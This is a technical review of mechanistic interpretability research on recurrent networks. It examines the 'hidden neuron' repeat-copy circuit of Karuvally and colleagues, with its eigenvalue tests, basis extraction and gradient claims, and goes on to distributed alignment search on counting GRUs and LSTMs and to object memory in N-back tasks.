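An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A change of basis doesn't affect eigenvalues, so in theory W_hh has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Φ, whatever directions the network uses for its variables. Researchers can therefore measure these eigenvalues before they know where the variables are. The eigenvalues are also the only thing that all factorisations of W_hh have in common. Karuvally and colleagues point out in the workshop paper that each choice of Ξ can give a different Φ, and so a different interpretation of the same weights.

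For repeat copy, the eigenvalues follow from the fact that every value returns to its original place after s steps. This means that Φˢ = I, so every eigenvalue λ must satisfy λˢ = 1. The solutions are the s-th roots of unity:

λₖ = cos(360° × k/s) + i sin(360° × k/s), for k = 0, 1, …, s−1

They are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 in the complex plane.

Each root λ occurs d times as an eigenvalue of Φ. For any nonzero vector v of d numbers, the variables can be filled with v, λv, λ²v, …, λˢ⁻¹v. Applying Φ moves v from the first variable to the last and each of the others one place down. Because λˢ = 1, the result is λ times the original contents, so they form an eigenvector. There are d independent choices of v, which give d independent eigenvectors for each root.

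With s = d = 8 there are 64 eigenvalues, in eight groups of eight, and neighbouring groups are 45° apart. An eigenvalue's angle is how far its pattern rotates at each step, so a pattern with an angle of 45° takes eight steps to return to its starting position. A magnitude of 1 means the pattern neither grows nor fades. The sum rule's eigenvalues, by contrast, are about 1.618 and −0.618, and its numbers eventually grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step.

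Karuvally and colleagues compare these predictions with the eigenvalues of trained networks. A match can show that a trained tanh network solves the task in a nearly linear way. It can't favour this circuit over another exact linear solution, because every linear network that performs repeat copy perfectly contains the same circuit, though its coordinates may differ. The state of any such network can be described by its next eight output vectors. At each step, the first vector moves to the end and the others move up one place, which is what Φ does.

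### The connection to models of memory

Ξ and Φ come from a model of how people recall a series of events. In a Hopfield network, the classic neural model of memory, each memory is a fixed pattern of activity, and the network's state moves towards the stored pattern most like its starting point and stays there. *General Sequential Episodic Memory Model* (Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann, 2023) adds connections that carry a delayed signal. After the state settles into one memory, this signal gradually makes that memory unstable and draws the state towards the next. The columns of Ξ are the stored memories, and Φ contains the connections that lead from one memory to another.

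This model has feature neurons, which hold the pattern, hidden neurons, which compare it with the stored memories, and a delayed copy of the feature neurons' activity. Each has its own time constant. To turn the model into a recurrent network, Karuvally and colleagues set the first time constant to 1 and the other two to 0, and let time advance in whole steps. They also replace the original way of setting the weights with one based on the pseudo-inverse, so that the memories need only be linearly independent. If V is the input to the feature neurons, the result is

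V(t+1) = Ξ Φᵀ Ξ† σ(V(t))

Writing h for σ(V) turns this into Elman's update rule without an input or a bias.

The derivation sets the delay to zero, which removes the feature that makes the original a working model of recall. In the original, the delayed signal has to change much more slowly than everything else so that the state has time to settle into each memory. The derivation also assumes that the norm of W_hh, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is at most 1, and the sum rule violates this assumption.

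The columns of Ξ also have different roles in the two models. In the memory model, each column is a stored pattern, such as a particular image, and the state visits one column at a time. In the circuit, the hidden state contains some amount of every column at once, and the network stores a number as the amount of each column. The conference abstract *Variable Memory* describes this as binding information directly in the network's activity.

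This difference affects how much a network can hold. *Exponential Dynamic Energy Network for High Capacity Sequence Memory* describes dense networks that can store more memories than they have neurons, because the memories are in the weights and the state only has to represent one at a time, whereas the repeat-copy circuit has to hold all its numbers in the state at once. Later models of sequential recall, such as *Memory flows* (2026), still move between stored memories, so their capacity results don't apply to variables.

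### Shifting as a travelling wave

In the 2024 paper, Karuvally and colleagues describe the same circuit as a travelling wave. The simplest equation for a wave that moves in one direction is

∂h/∂t = ν ∂h/∂x

where x is position and ν is speed. A pattern that obeys this equation moves along without changing shape. In a network, position and time come in whole steps. Replacing the derivatives with differences, and setting the speed to one place per step, gives

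h(x, t+1) − h(x, t) = h(x+1, t) − h(x, t)

so h(x, t+1) = h(x+1, t). The value at each place moves to the place before it, just as Φ copies each variable into the preceding one.

Each entry of the input vectors has its own wave, so there are d waves. They start at place s, where f supplies a new value at every step, and travel down to place 1, where they leave. In repeat copy, each value that leaves at place 1 re-enters at place s, so the waves travel in a ring.

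The researchers contrast their model with the view that working memory keeps each item in a fixed location. I think the difference is mostly in what counts as a variable. A variable defined as "the second input" changes location at every step, while one defined as "the input two steps ago" stays in the same location and changes value. Both descriptions fit the same Φ. They also prove that the wave model can represent any history-dependent dynamical system, but this adds little, because the model allows f to be any function, including the system's own rule.

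The wave passes through the variable memories and may not be visible across the physical neurons, hence "hidden" in the title. Keller, Welling and colleagues (2023), in *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning*, built a network in which the wave crosses the neurons themselves. They arranged the neurons in rings and set the initial recurrent weights so that activity moves one neuron along at each step. A plot of the trained network's activity over time shows diagonal bands, which are visible without a change of basis because the researchers chose the neuron axes for the wave in advance.

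### Does the circuit solve the vanishing gradient problem?

Training uses gradients, which measure how a small change in a weight or an earlier activity would affect the error. To reach an early input, the gradient passes back through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by W_hh and the slope of σ. If these multiplications shrink the gradient, the network learns very slowly, or not at all, to use early inputs. This is the vanishing gradient problem.

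Karuvally and colleagues claim that the wave model eliminates the problem. They consider the effect of the first input on the error at step s + 1. In an ordinary network, the usual formula for this effect contains s factors of W_hh. In the wave model, the hidden state at step s still contains the first input, stored in variable 1, so the gradient from variable 1 to the next output contains only one factor of W_hh.

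But the first input reached variable 1 only because the network had already multiplied it s − 1 times by W_hh. The gradient has to pass back through the same multiplications, which the argument omits because it starts from the finished wave. The gradient does keep its size in repeat copy, but that is because Φ only rearranges the values there, so multiplying by it repeatedly doesn't shrink them.

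Moving values from place to place doesn't guarantee that the gradient stays stable. If each copy kept 90% of the value, the gradient would fall to 43% after eight steps and about 0.003% after 100. At 110%, it would grow nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Tanh also shrinks the gradient, because its slope is below 1 except at zero. At an activity of 0.5 the slope is 0.75, which would leave about 10% of the gradient after eight steps unless larger weights made up the loss.

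The claim is correct for a network that already has the circuit, with copying strengths close to 1, but it doesn't explain how training finds the circuit. An appendix to the same paper describes linear systems of this kind as difficult to learn by gradient descent, because strengths not close to 1 can make the stored values fade or grow.

The networks in these experiments have to learn the circuit from random initial weights. Karuvally and colleagues draw each weight from between −1/√N and 1/√N, where N is the number of neurons. Multiplying by such a matrix shrinks a typical vector to about 58% of its length, so only about 1% is left after eight steps, even ignoring tanh. In repeat copy with s = 8, each input is first used at least eight steps after it arrives. The researchers also limited the size of the gradients, and began by scoring only the first 10 output steps, extending this towards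 100 as the network improved. They report that the gradual extension made training more efficient but didn't change the results.

An experiment by Keller and colleagues helps separate the benefits of shifting from those of preserving gradients. Their network had to remember ten symbols, wait, and then repeat them. With a wait of 30 steps, its mean squared error was about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ when it started with shifting weights and 7 × 10⁻⁴ when it didn't. They also tested a fully connected ReLU network that started with the identity matrix, which neither moves nor shrinks the activities. This should have protected the network fairly well from vanishing gradients at the start, but its error was 2 × 10⁻³. The error dropped to 2 × 10⁻⁷ when the same network started with the shift matrix instead.

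This suggests that much of the advantage comes from keeping successive inputs apart. With the identity matrix, the network adds each new input to the same place as the last, so repeated symbols add together and their order is lost. A shift moves the old input elsewhere before the network adds the new one.

Keller and colleagues found that waves could also develop in networks that started from random weights. But those networks connected only nearby neurons and used the same weights at every position on the ring, which probably makes a shift much easier to learn than in a fully connected Elman network. Karuvally and colleagues report that their Elman networks also started from random weights and reached nearly the predicted eigenvalues, so weak early gradients evidently don't prevent training from finding the circuit when s = 8. Neither team explains how training finds these solutions.

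## How are hidden neurons extracted from a trained network, and do trained networks have them?

The recurrent matrix of a trained repeat-copy network with 128 neurons has 16,384 entries, and inspecting them doesn't reveal which directions hold the eight inputs. Karuvally and colleagues start with variable s, the only one whose position the circuit fixes in advance. The network outputs the contents of s at every step, so the readout weights should reveal the directions that hold it.

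### Working back from the readout

Let Ψₖ be the set of d directions that store variable k, one for each number in it. The circuit predicts that the rows of W_r are the reading vectors for variable s. Karuvally and colleagues turn these into storage directions with a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for an inverse when a matrix isn't square:

Ψₛ = W_r†

At each step, the circuit copies variable k into variable k − 1. Multiplying the directions of variable s by W_hh should therefore give those of variable s − 1, and further multiplications give the rest:

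Ψₖ = (W_hh)ˢ⁻ᵏ W_r†

The two-neuron network that swaps a and b has W_hh = diag(1, −1). It reads variable 2 with (1, −1)/√2, so the pseudo-inverse gives the same vector as the storage direction. Multiplying that vector by W_hh gives (1, 1)/√2, which is where the network stores variable 1.

A trained matrix also has directions along which activity decays. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, only 0.4% of the activity is left after eight steps. Such directions can't hold a value for long, but they can skew the estimates of the directions that do. The algorithm therefore subtracts from each Ψₖ its projection onto every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude. This cutoff is rather strict, since a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99 still keeps 37% of its activity after 100 steps.

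Eight variables of eight numbers each take up 64 of the hidden state's 128 dimensions. To describe the rest, the researchers run the network and subtract from each hidden state the part that lies in the variable memories. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the remainders vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on.

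The last step is to rewrite the network in the new coordinates. If Ψ contains all the variable memories side by side, Ψ†h gives their contents and Ψ†W_hhΨ gives the interaction matrix. In the swap network, these are (a, b) and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Two other blocks of the rewritten matrix show how strongly the variable memories and the remaining directions affect each other.

### Two versions of the rule

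The longer 2023 paper gives the rule above in its text, but its printed algorithm has a different one. With the input weights left out, it reads

Ψₖ = (W_hhᵀ)ᵏ W_r†

The 2024 paper gives only this second version. The difference comes from the workshop paper, where Karuvally and colleagues estimate the directions in two ways and take a weighted average. One estimate starts from the input weights, which should write into variable s, and propagates them forward in time with W_hh. The other starts from the readout and propagates it backward in time with the transpose of W_hh.

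In repeat copy, going backward k steps from variable s leads to variable k, because the values travel in a ring. But a matrix's transpose undoes it only if the matrix is orthogonal, meaning it preserves all lengths and angles. So the two versions agree if W_hh shifts the variables in a ring without distorting them, but not in general.

A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a network stores a along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1), and swaps their values at every step. Its state is (a + b, b), its recurrent matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, −1), and it reads b with the vector (0, 1).

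The pseudo-inverse of this readout is also (0, 1), although the network stores b along (1, 1). The readout weights alone aren't enough to find (1, 1), because the readout doesn't use the first coordinate. Multiplying (0, 1) by W_hh gives (0, −1), which lies on the same line, so the first version doesn't produce two independent directions.

The second version gives (1, −1). This vector reads out a, since (1, −1) · (a + b, b) = a, but it isn't the direction in which the network stores a.

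In a linear network with no further input, the output k steps from now is W_r(W_hh)ᵏh, so the rows of W_r(W_hh)ᵏ are reading vectors for that output. In repeat copy, this output is whatever variable k holds. Applying the transpose of W_hh to W_rᵀ instead of W_r† therefore gives correct reading vectors in any linear network that solves the task, even if its storage directions aren't perpendicular. In the example, these vectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and inverting the matrix they form gives the storage directions (1, 0) and (1, 1).

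All of these methods give the same result when the storage directions are perpendicular and of equal length. Trained networks may be close enough to this that the choice matters little, but anyone repeating the analysis would need to check the released code to see which one produced the pictures.

### Rules that combine values too early

Both versions work poorly on rules that use a value soon after it arrives. In the sum rule with s = 2, one step moves the contents of variable 2 into variable 1 and also adds them into the new variable 2. Multiplying ψ₂ by W_hh therefore gives ψ₁ + ψ₂, where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the directions that store the two variables, but the algorithm uses this sum as ψ₁. A state that holds the values 1 and 2 would then appear to hold 1 and 1.

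In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Karuvally and colleagues report that the algorithm fails to find the right basis in some tasks, and they attribute the failure to this effect. The algorithm works only if f does almost nothing until all the variables have their values. In repeat copy, f has no effect before then, and they say its effect is negligible in some of their other tasks.

### The experiment

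The main comparison in Karuvally and colleagues' experiment is between the eigenvalues of the trained W_hh and those of the predicted interaction matrix. Eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of basis, so the comparison doesn't use the extracted directions, and errors in extracting them can't affect the result.

The networks were tanh Elman networks without biases, with 64 or 128 neurons. They were trained on four tasks, each with eight input vectors of eight numbers. T1 is repeat copy, and T2 to T4 rearrange entries from several earlier vectors. Training used an L2 penalty on the squared weights, at strengths of 0, 0.001 and 0.1. Each combination of task, size and penalty used 20 random seeds.

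The table gives the average error in the angles of the eigenvalues (presumably in radians), with test accuracy in brackets. A dash means the researchers couldn't compute the error because the trained and predicted matrices had different ranks. "Rank" here probably means the number of eigenvalues large enough to sustain activity, since a trained matrix almost never has an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

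| Neurons | L2 penalty | T1 (repeat copy) | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | — (0.97) | 0.0075 (1.00) | 0.0026 (1.00) | 0.0112 (0.94) |
| 64 | 0.001 | — (0.88) | — (0.85) | 0.0010 (0.97) | 0.0011 (1.00) |
| 64 | 0.1 | — (0.50) | — (0.50) | — (0.50) | — (0.50) |
| 128 | 0 | 0.0005 (1.00) | 0.0055 (0.98) | 0.0031 (0.98) | 0.0022 (1.00) |
| 128 | 0.001 | — (0.93) | 0.0031 (0.98) | 0.0005 (1.00) | 0.0006 (1.00) |
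| 128 | 0.1 | — (0.50) | — (0.50) | — (0.50) | — (0.50) |

For repeat copy with 128 neurons and no penalty, the error is 0.0005 radians, or about 0.03 degrees. The predicted eigenvalues lie in eight directions, 45 degrees apart, so an angle chosen at random would miss the nearest one by 11.25 degrees on average, nearly 400 times as much. The largest error in the table is 0.0112 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. The error is small in 12 of the 13 settings where accuracy was at least 0.94.

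The exception is repeat copy with 64 neurons and no penalty, which Karuvally and colleagues attribute to bottleneck superposition. In this case, accuracy reached 0.97 with the wrong number of lasting eigenvalues, which shows that a network can do well on the task without the predicted circuit.

At a penalty of 0.1, the networks had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing when every number is −1 or 1. They didn't learn the tasks, so their results aren't evidence for or against the circuit.

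The weaker penalty also spoiled the match for repeat copy with 128 neurons, twice as many as the task needs, probably because the task's memory requires large weights. The sum of the squared entries of a matrix is at least the sum of the squared magnitudes of its eigenvalues, so 64 eigenvalues of magnitude 1 or more require squared recurrent weights that add up to at least 64. At the start of training, they add up to about 43 in a network of this size. The weights therefore have to grow for repeat copy, while the penalty shrinks them. The other tasks need fewer dimensions, which would explain why the match held for most of them under the weaker penalty.

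The table gives averages but not how much the results varied between seeds, and a dash doesn't show how many of the 20 networks had the wrong rank.

### What the new coordinates look like

In the repeat-copy networks that match the theory, the rewritten hidden states are easy to follow. In the workshop paper, Karuvally and colleagues fed a network the text "3141" as a series of binary vectors. After the first step, variable s held the first vector and most variable memories were near zero. At the next step, the first vector moved down one place and the second took its position. After the last input, the vectors kept moving one place per step, and each returned to variable s when it was due to be output.

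For the pictures from larger versions of the task, the researchers rescaled the activity in each variable memory to the same standard deviation before assigning colours. Otherwise, some memories would have looked fainter because the network copies some values more strongly. The pictures therefore show the pattern of signs but don't show differences in strength between memories. Only the signs matter for inputs of −1 and 1, but a network storing arbitrary numbers would also have to preserve their sizes.

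The rewritten weights also copy each variable into the one before it, as predicted, and put the result of f into variable 8. In T2, this result combines entries from several variables. The dimensions that T2 never uses are missing, as the researchers' idea of an optimised basis predicts. In the workshop paper's repeat-copy network, the variable memories interacted only weakly with the other directions.

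How strong this evidence is depends on which version of the rule produced the picture. In the first version, Ψₖ₋₁ is defined as W_hh times Ψₖ, so the copying pattern appears for almost any matrix, trained or not. Only the last step, from variable 1 back to variable 8, could fail, and its result mostly follows from the eigenvalues already in the table. If they are all eighth roots of unity, multiplying a vector by W_hh eight times normally returns the original vector. In the second version, the copying pattern isn't guaranteed, so a clean picture would show that W_hh roughly preserves lengths and angles among the variables.

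The pictures of the hidden states are better evidence, because what they show isn't guaranteed in advance. In the network with storage directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the extraction would have mixed the two values or failed altogether. When the real inputs appear one by one in the right places, the directions must be nearly right, at least for that run.

A variable memory has to give the correct value for every input sequence, but the papers show this only in pictures of individual networks. They don't report how often the extracted values matched the inputs over many sequences, or how many of the 20 seeds produced readable pictures.

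T3 matches less well. Karuvally and colleagues show that during the first three steps, activity that soon dies out obscures the contents of the variables. By step 16 the contents evolve as predicted, with each new vector in variable 8. The theory has no general account of how the inputs get into the variables, which is consistent with this weaker match.

The extraction can fail even when the eigenvalues match, which Karuvally and colleagues attribute to small errors in the pseudo-inverse. Suppose two values lie along the nearly parallel directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The vectors that read these values are (1, −100) and (0, 100), so an error of only 0.01 in the second neuron changes each reading by 1, as much as the stored value. An unreadable picture might therefore come from a network that follows the circuit or from one that doesn't, such as a network that stored 80 bits in about 63 dimensions.

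The researchers suggest that one could "fix" a trained network by editing particular entries of the extracted matrix, for example to improve storage or correct an error in f, but they don't report trying it. Editing one hidden neuron and checking that the right output changes would be a much stronger test of the coordinates than inspecting them.

### What matching angles can establish

Two matrices that differ only by a change of basis have the same eigenvalues, but the reverse isn't true. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has the same eigenvalues as the identity matrix, both equal to 1. The identity leaves every vector unchanged, while the other matrix adds the second entry to the first at every step, so the first entry keeps growing. In repeat copy, each eigenvalue appears eight times, so matrices with the same eigenvalues can easily differ in this way.

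Matching eigenvalues also don't identify the variables. The swap network showed that even the whole recurrent matrix doesn't identify them without the input and readout weights.

The comparison covers only the angles and the number of lasting eigenvalues. Karuvally and colleagues leave out the magnitudes because tanh stops activity from growing without limit. They argue that as long as a magnitude is at least 1, the angle determines the long-term behaviour. In a linear network the magnitudes would matter, because a magnitude above 1 makes the stored values grow without limit.

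The eigenvalues' magnitudes vary with the starting weights. With eight vectors of four numbers and the usual uniform starting weights, a repeat-copy network ended with 32 eigenvalues almost exactly on the unit circle, as predicted. When the researchers drew the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution with a larger variance, most seeds gave 32 eigenvalues at the same angles but outside the circle. The networks with larger eigenvalues usually kept repeating the sequence correctly for longer, the opposite of what we would expect from the linear circuit.

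For example, suppose a single tanh neuron feeds back to itself with a weight of 1.1, so that x becomes tanh(1.1x) at each step. Any positive starting value eventually settles near 0.50 and any negative one near −0.50, so the neuron's state preserves the sign of its input indefinitely but not the size.

Something similar may happen in the trained networks, whose inputs are only ever −1 or 1. The hidden neurons would then hold bits, and calling them "variables" would wrongly imply that they can hold any number. The experiments don't test this, because they never store any other values.

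This also complicates linearization, which is accurate only near a fixed point. If eigenvalues at the all-zero state are larger than 1, the state moves away from zero until the curvature of tanh stops it, and the linear approximation is no longer exact there. Karuvally and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis applies only if the networks stay in nearly linear regions, and they find it interesting that the trained networks seem to do so.

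I think this near-linearity is the main finding. An exactly linear network that performs repeat copy perfectly must contain the circuit, and so must have hidden neurons, but a tanh network could solve the task in other ways. With enough neurons and no weight penalty, the trained networks had the number of lasting dimensions that a linear solution needs, at almost exactly the angles it needs. This would be unlikely if they stored the inputs in a very different way.

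A more direct test would predict the next eight outputs from a hidden state with the linear formula W_r(W_hh)ᵏh and compare their signs with those of the tanh network's outputs. This would need no pseudo-inverse and would give a score for every network.

Karuvally and colleagues also tracked the gradient during training. Early in training, it shrank exponentially as it was propagated back to the first inputs. This shrinkage nearly disappeared around when the largest eigenvalue passed 1 in magnitude, which they take as the moment the travelling waves form. But any network that learns to hold information for many steps must stop losing it, so this is evidence of lasting memory and only weak evidence of the particular circuit.

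### Has anyone else found the same thing?

Nobody appears to have replicated these results independently. The first version of the travelling-wave paper contains exactly the same table as the longer 2023 paper. The published 2024 version repeats the rows but leaves out the penalty of 0.1 and adds networks with biases.

The added networks have biases, which can move the fixed point away from zero, so Karuvally and colleagues first search for a state that the update leaves unchanged and linearize around it. The errors are similar, from 0.0005 to 0.0152, and every network setting with a reported error has an accuracy of 1.00. Repeat copy again matches only with 128 neurons and no penalty. So the result doesn't depend on leaving out the biases, but the extension is modest, since the same group tested the same four tasks.

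In related work, Keller and colleagues compare a hidden state that carries waves to a stack onto which the network pushes each new input. But in their main experiments they built the shift into the starting weights, so the results can't show whether an ordinary Elman network has hidden coordinates in which its state shifts.

Karuvally and colleagues present their results as support for universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar mechanisms. Some evidence suggests that the hypothesis doesn't hold for memory in general. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) reports that four distinct mechanisms could emerge among thousands of recurrent networks trained on a different working-memory task. The networks that relied on slow manifolds, regions where the state drifts slowly, forgot the stimuli over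 time instead of holding them at stable states.

The two findings are compatible because some tasks constrain the solution more than others. A network that must repeat 64 independent bits for 100 steps has to remember all of them, and if it is nearly linear, this almost fully determines its eigenvalues. A task that requires less memory can have many good solutions. The repeat-copy networks may therefore have learned the same circuit more because of the task's demands than because of any general tendency of recurrent networks to learn it.

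## What do interventions and independent measurements show?

Karuvally and colleagues didn't report editing the hidden neurons they extracted. Other researchers have made this kind of edit in recurrent networks that count, or have looked for separate subspaces in working-memory networks and in the brains of monkeys. None of them tested the repeat-copy circuit, but their results are relevant to the broader idea that recurrent networks keep variables along fixed directions that don't have to line up with the neurons.

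Editing the hidden state matters because a variable can be readable from it without affecting what the network does. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both hold a number n, but the network computes its output and next hidden state, including the new copy of n in neuron 1, from neuron 2 alone. A decoder (a readout fitted after training) would recover n perfectly from neuron 1, but changing neuron 1 would not affect the output.

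Neurons that track a variable can also be only a small part of what the network uses to represent it. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) examined a 20-unit LSTM that had learned to count. Two of its units followed the count closely, but copying both units' activities from one run into another transferred the count in only about 40% of cases. The failures showed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

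### Swapping part of a state

To find which part of the state to copy, Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method starts from a simple program that might describe what the network does. The experimenter runs the program on two inputs, a source and a target, and copies one variable's value from the source run into the target run. If the network works like the program, copying the corresponding part of its state should produce the same output as the program gives after the copy.

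Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h = (0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂)

The network outputs "true" if its neurons' activations sum to more than 1.8. When the target input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), copying x₁ from source to target makes both inputs 1, so the program predicts "true". But copying neuron 1 gives the state (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If we first undo the rotation, the coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Replacing x₁ and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

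In a trained network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so the method learns it. For a rotation matrix Q, the edited state is

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source]

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each rotated coordinate to copy from the source and a 0 for each one to leave alone. Gradient descent adjusts Q until the network's outputs after the swap match the program's predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay frozen. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output is the one the program predicts.

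Geiger and colleagues tried this on networks without recurrence. One was a small feedforward network that received two pairs of objects and judged whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both contained equal objects or both contained unequal ones. With a learned rotation, copying the two variables that represent whether each pair is equal reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the best settings, compared with 0.60 for the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search. These scores are somewhat inflated because they were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation.

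Even a perfect score can leave it unclear which variable a network stores. In BERT, a language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A further search found separate representations of the two words within that subspace, with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so BERT had apparently stored the pair of words rather than the relation between them.

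### Networks that count

Grant and colleagues trained GRUs and LSTMs on a matching task. The network reads between 1 and 20 symbols, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of responses followed by an end marker. The Multi-Object version has three input symbols and a separate response symbol. The Single-Object version has one input symbol and a different response symbol. The Same-Object version uses the same symbol for input and response, so the network has to combine it with the phase of the task to determine which way to count. The researchers excluded the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 from training and analysed only networks that were over 99% accurate.

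At least two programs solve the task. Up-Down keeps a single Count, which rises with each input symbol and falls with each response. It also keeps a Phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared, and it stops when the Count returns to zero. Up-Up keeps separate totals of the inputs (the Demo Count) and the responses (the Resp Count), and stops when they are equal. The two programs give identical outputs when run normally, so they can be distinguished only by intervention.

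An imaginary two-neuron counter stores the Count along (1, 1)/√2 and the Phase, 0 or 1, along (1, −1)/√2. The target run has received three inputs and the trigger and produced one response, so its Count is 2, its Phase is 1, and its state is (2.12, 0.71). The source run has received three inputs and no trigger, so its Count is 3, its Phase is 0, and its state is (2.12, 2.12). Copying neuron 1 from the source to the target changes nothing, because it is 2.12 in both runs. Copying neuron 2 turns the target state into the source state, which sends the network back to the input phase. Copying the value along (1, 1)/√2 gives (2.83, 1.41), and the network should now produce three more responses instead of two. This Count swap succeeds only if every remaining symbol is right, including the end marker.

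For each variable, Grant and colleagues trained the alignment on 10,000 swaps and tested it on held-out swaps. They used both rotations and general invertible linear maps, which can also stretch and skew the state. The table gives the accuracies for the Count from Up-Down and the Demo Count from Up-Up.

| Network | Map | Variable | Multi-Object | Single-Object | Same-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
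| GRU | Rotation | Count | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| GRU | Rotation | Demo Count | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| GRU | Linear | Count | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GRU | Linear | Demo Count | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| LSTM | Rotation | Count | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| LSTM | Rotation | Demo Count | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LSTM | Linear | Count | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | Linear | Demo Count | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

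With rotations, the Multi-Object and Single-Object results clearly favour Up-Down. This is good evidence that the network uses a number variable spread over many neurons. The test also fails, as it should, in small transformers, which solve the same task without carrying a running total from step to step. In them, a rotation for the Count reached only 0.11 to 0.13.

The Same-Object GRUs fit neither program under a rotation. In the one GRU that Grant and colleagues plotted, the state moves along a line as inputs arrive, jumps at the trigger to the start of a parallel line, and then moves in the same direction. Its speed along the second line depends on how many inputs there were. To imitate this, the researchers wrote a third program that takes larger steps when there are fewer responses to make, but it reached only 58% with a rotation.

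These results concern subspaces, which aren't necessarily single hidden neurons. Most of the swaps in the table replaced 16 or 64 of the state's 128 dimensions. When Grant and colleagues let a linear map replace only one coordinate, accuracy for the Count was still 0.94 in Multi-Object GRUs and 0.92 in LSTMs, so one direction carries most of the information about the Count in those models. In Same-Object GRUs, accuracy was 0.68.

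The Count is less exact than a variable in a computer program. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or when the source and target counts were far apart. Grant and colleagues call such variables "graded". They note that the networks get more practice with small numbers, since every long sequence also passes through the small counts. This may partly explain the pattern.

### Why a more flexible map proves less

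Grant and colleagues describe linear maps as perhaps less diagnostic of the network's own solution. They point out that Up-Down's Count is Up-Up's Demo Count minus its Resp Count, so a linear map can build one program's variables from the other's. Judged by linear maps alone, a GRU trained on the Multi-Object task would seem to follow both programs at once. Grant and colleagues don't conclude from the 0.99 that Same-Object GRUs have a distinct Count in the way Multi-Object GRUs do.

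A network can pass the test for a program it doesn't follow. Suppose a network uses Up-Down, but one spare neuron holds a trace equal to a tenth of the number of responses so far, and nothing in the network uses this trace. In the first run, after five inputs and two responses, the Count is 3 and the trace is 0.2. In the source run, after eight inputs and three responses, the Count is 5 and the trace is 0.3. Up-Up predicts that copying the Demo Count from the source run into the first run will leave 8 − 2 = 6 responses to go.

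A linear map can define the Demo Count as the Count plus ten times the trace, and the Resp Count as ten times the trace. If an experimenter sets the Demo Count to 8 and holds the Resp Count at 2, the Count becomes 6 and the trace becomes 0.2. The network then produces six more responses and passes the test, although it did not use the trace before the intervention.

No rotation can do this, because a rotation has to write a variable along the same direction it reads it from. Here it must read the Demo Count mostly from the trace, so it also writes mostly to the trace, and the Count moves only from 3 to 3.03. A linear map can read from one direction and write to another, so it can move information from a direction the network doesn't use to one it does.

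The trained networks probably keep some such record. A state containing only the Count and the Phase would be the same after five inputs and two responses as after eight inputs and five responses, so no map could reliably recover the Demo Count from it. The high linear scores show that the state contains enough information to steer the network as if it followed Up-Up, but not that the network actually follows it.

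Using a rotation can lead to the opposite error, because the score might be low even when the network does store the variables, if their directions aren't perpendicular. For example, a network can store both a along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1), but no rotation can swap one without disturbing the other. In Multi-Object GRUs, the scores rose with the width of the hidden state, and Grant and colleagues speculate that variables are more likely to be perpendicular when the hidden state has more dimensions. Researchers who intervened on other GRUs have found nonlinear codes, for which neither kind of map is enough.

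A flexible search can't always produce a high score. Even with linear maps, the third program reached only 72% in a Multi-Object GRU and 89% in a Same-Object one. Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on untrained feedforward networks that performed at chance. The search couldn't raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network contains many accidental mechanisms that the search can use. A high score is therefore stronger evidence when the network is small, the map is restricted, and rival programs score badly under the same conditions.

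### Memories that move as they age

Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024), in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, studied how a network keeps several inputs apart, which a counter can't show because it keeps only one running number. They used the N-back task, in which the network sees a series of objects and must report whether each matches the one N steps earlier. They fed rendered images of three-dimensional objects through a pretrained vision network into a plain recurrent network, a GRU or an LSTM. The networks had to compare location, category or identity, with N from 1 to 3, for nine tasks in total.

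The researchers set out three ways the state might be organised:

- Each position in the sequence has its own subspace, and an object stays in the same one until the network needs it. These are fixed slots.
- Each age has its own subspace, so an object moves from the "just arrived" subspace to the "one step ago" subspace and so on.
- Objects move with age, but each object in the sequence has its own separate series of subspaces.

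To test whether the network stores objects in fixed slots, Lei and colleagues trained a decoder on the state at the moment an object arrived, then applied it to the same object at later steps. The decoder worked poorly, so the objects don't stay in fixed slots. It worked somewhat better at the step where the network had to recall the object, which suggests that the memory partly returns to its original format for the comparison.

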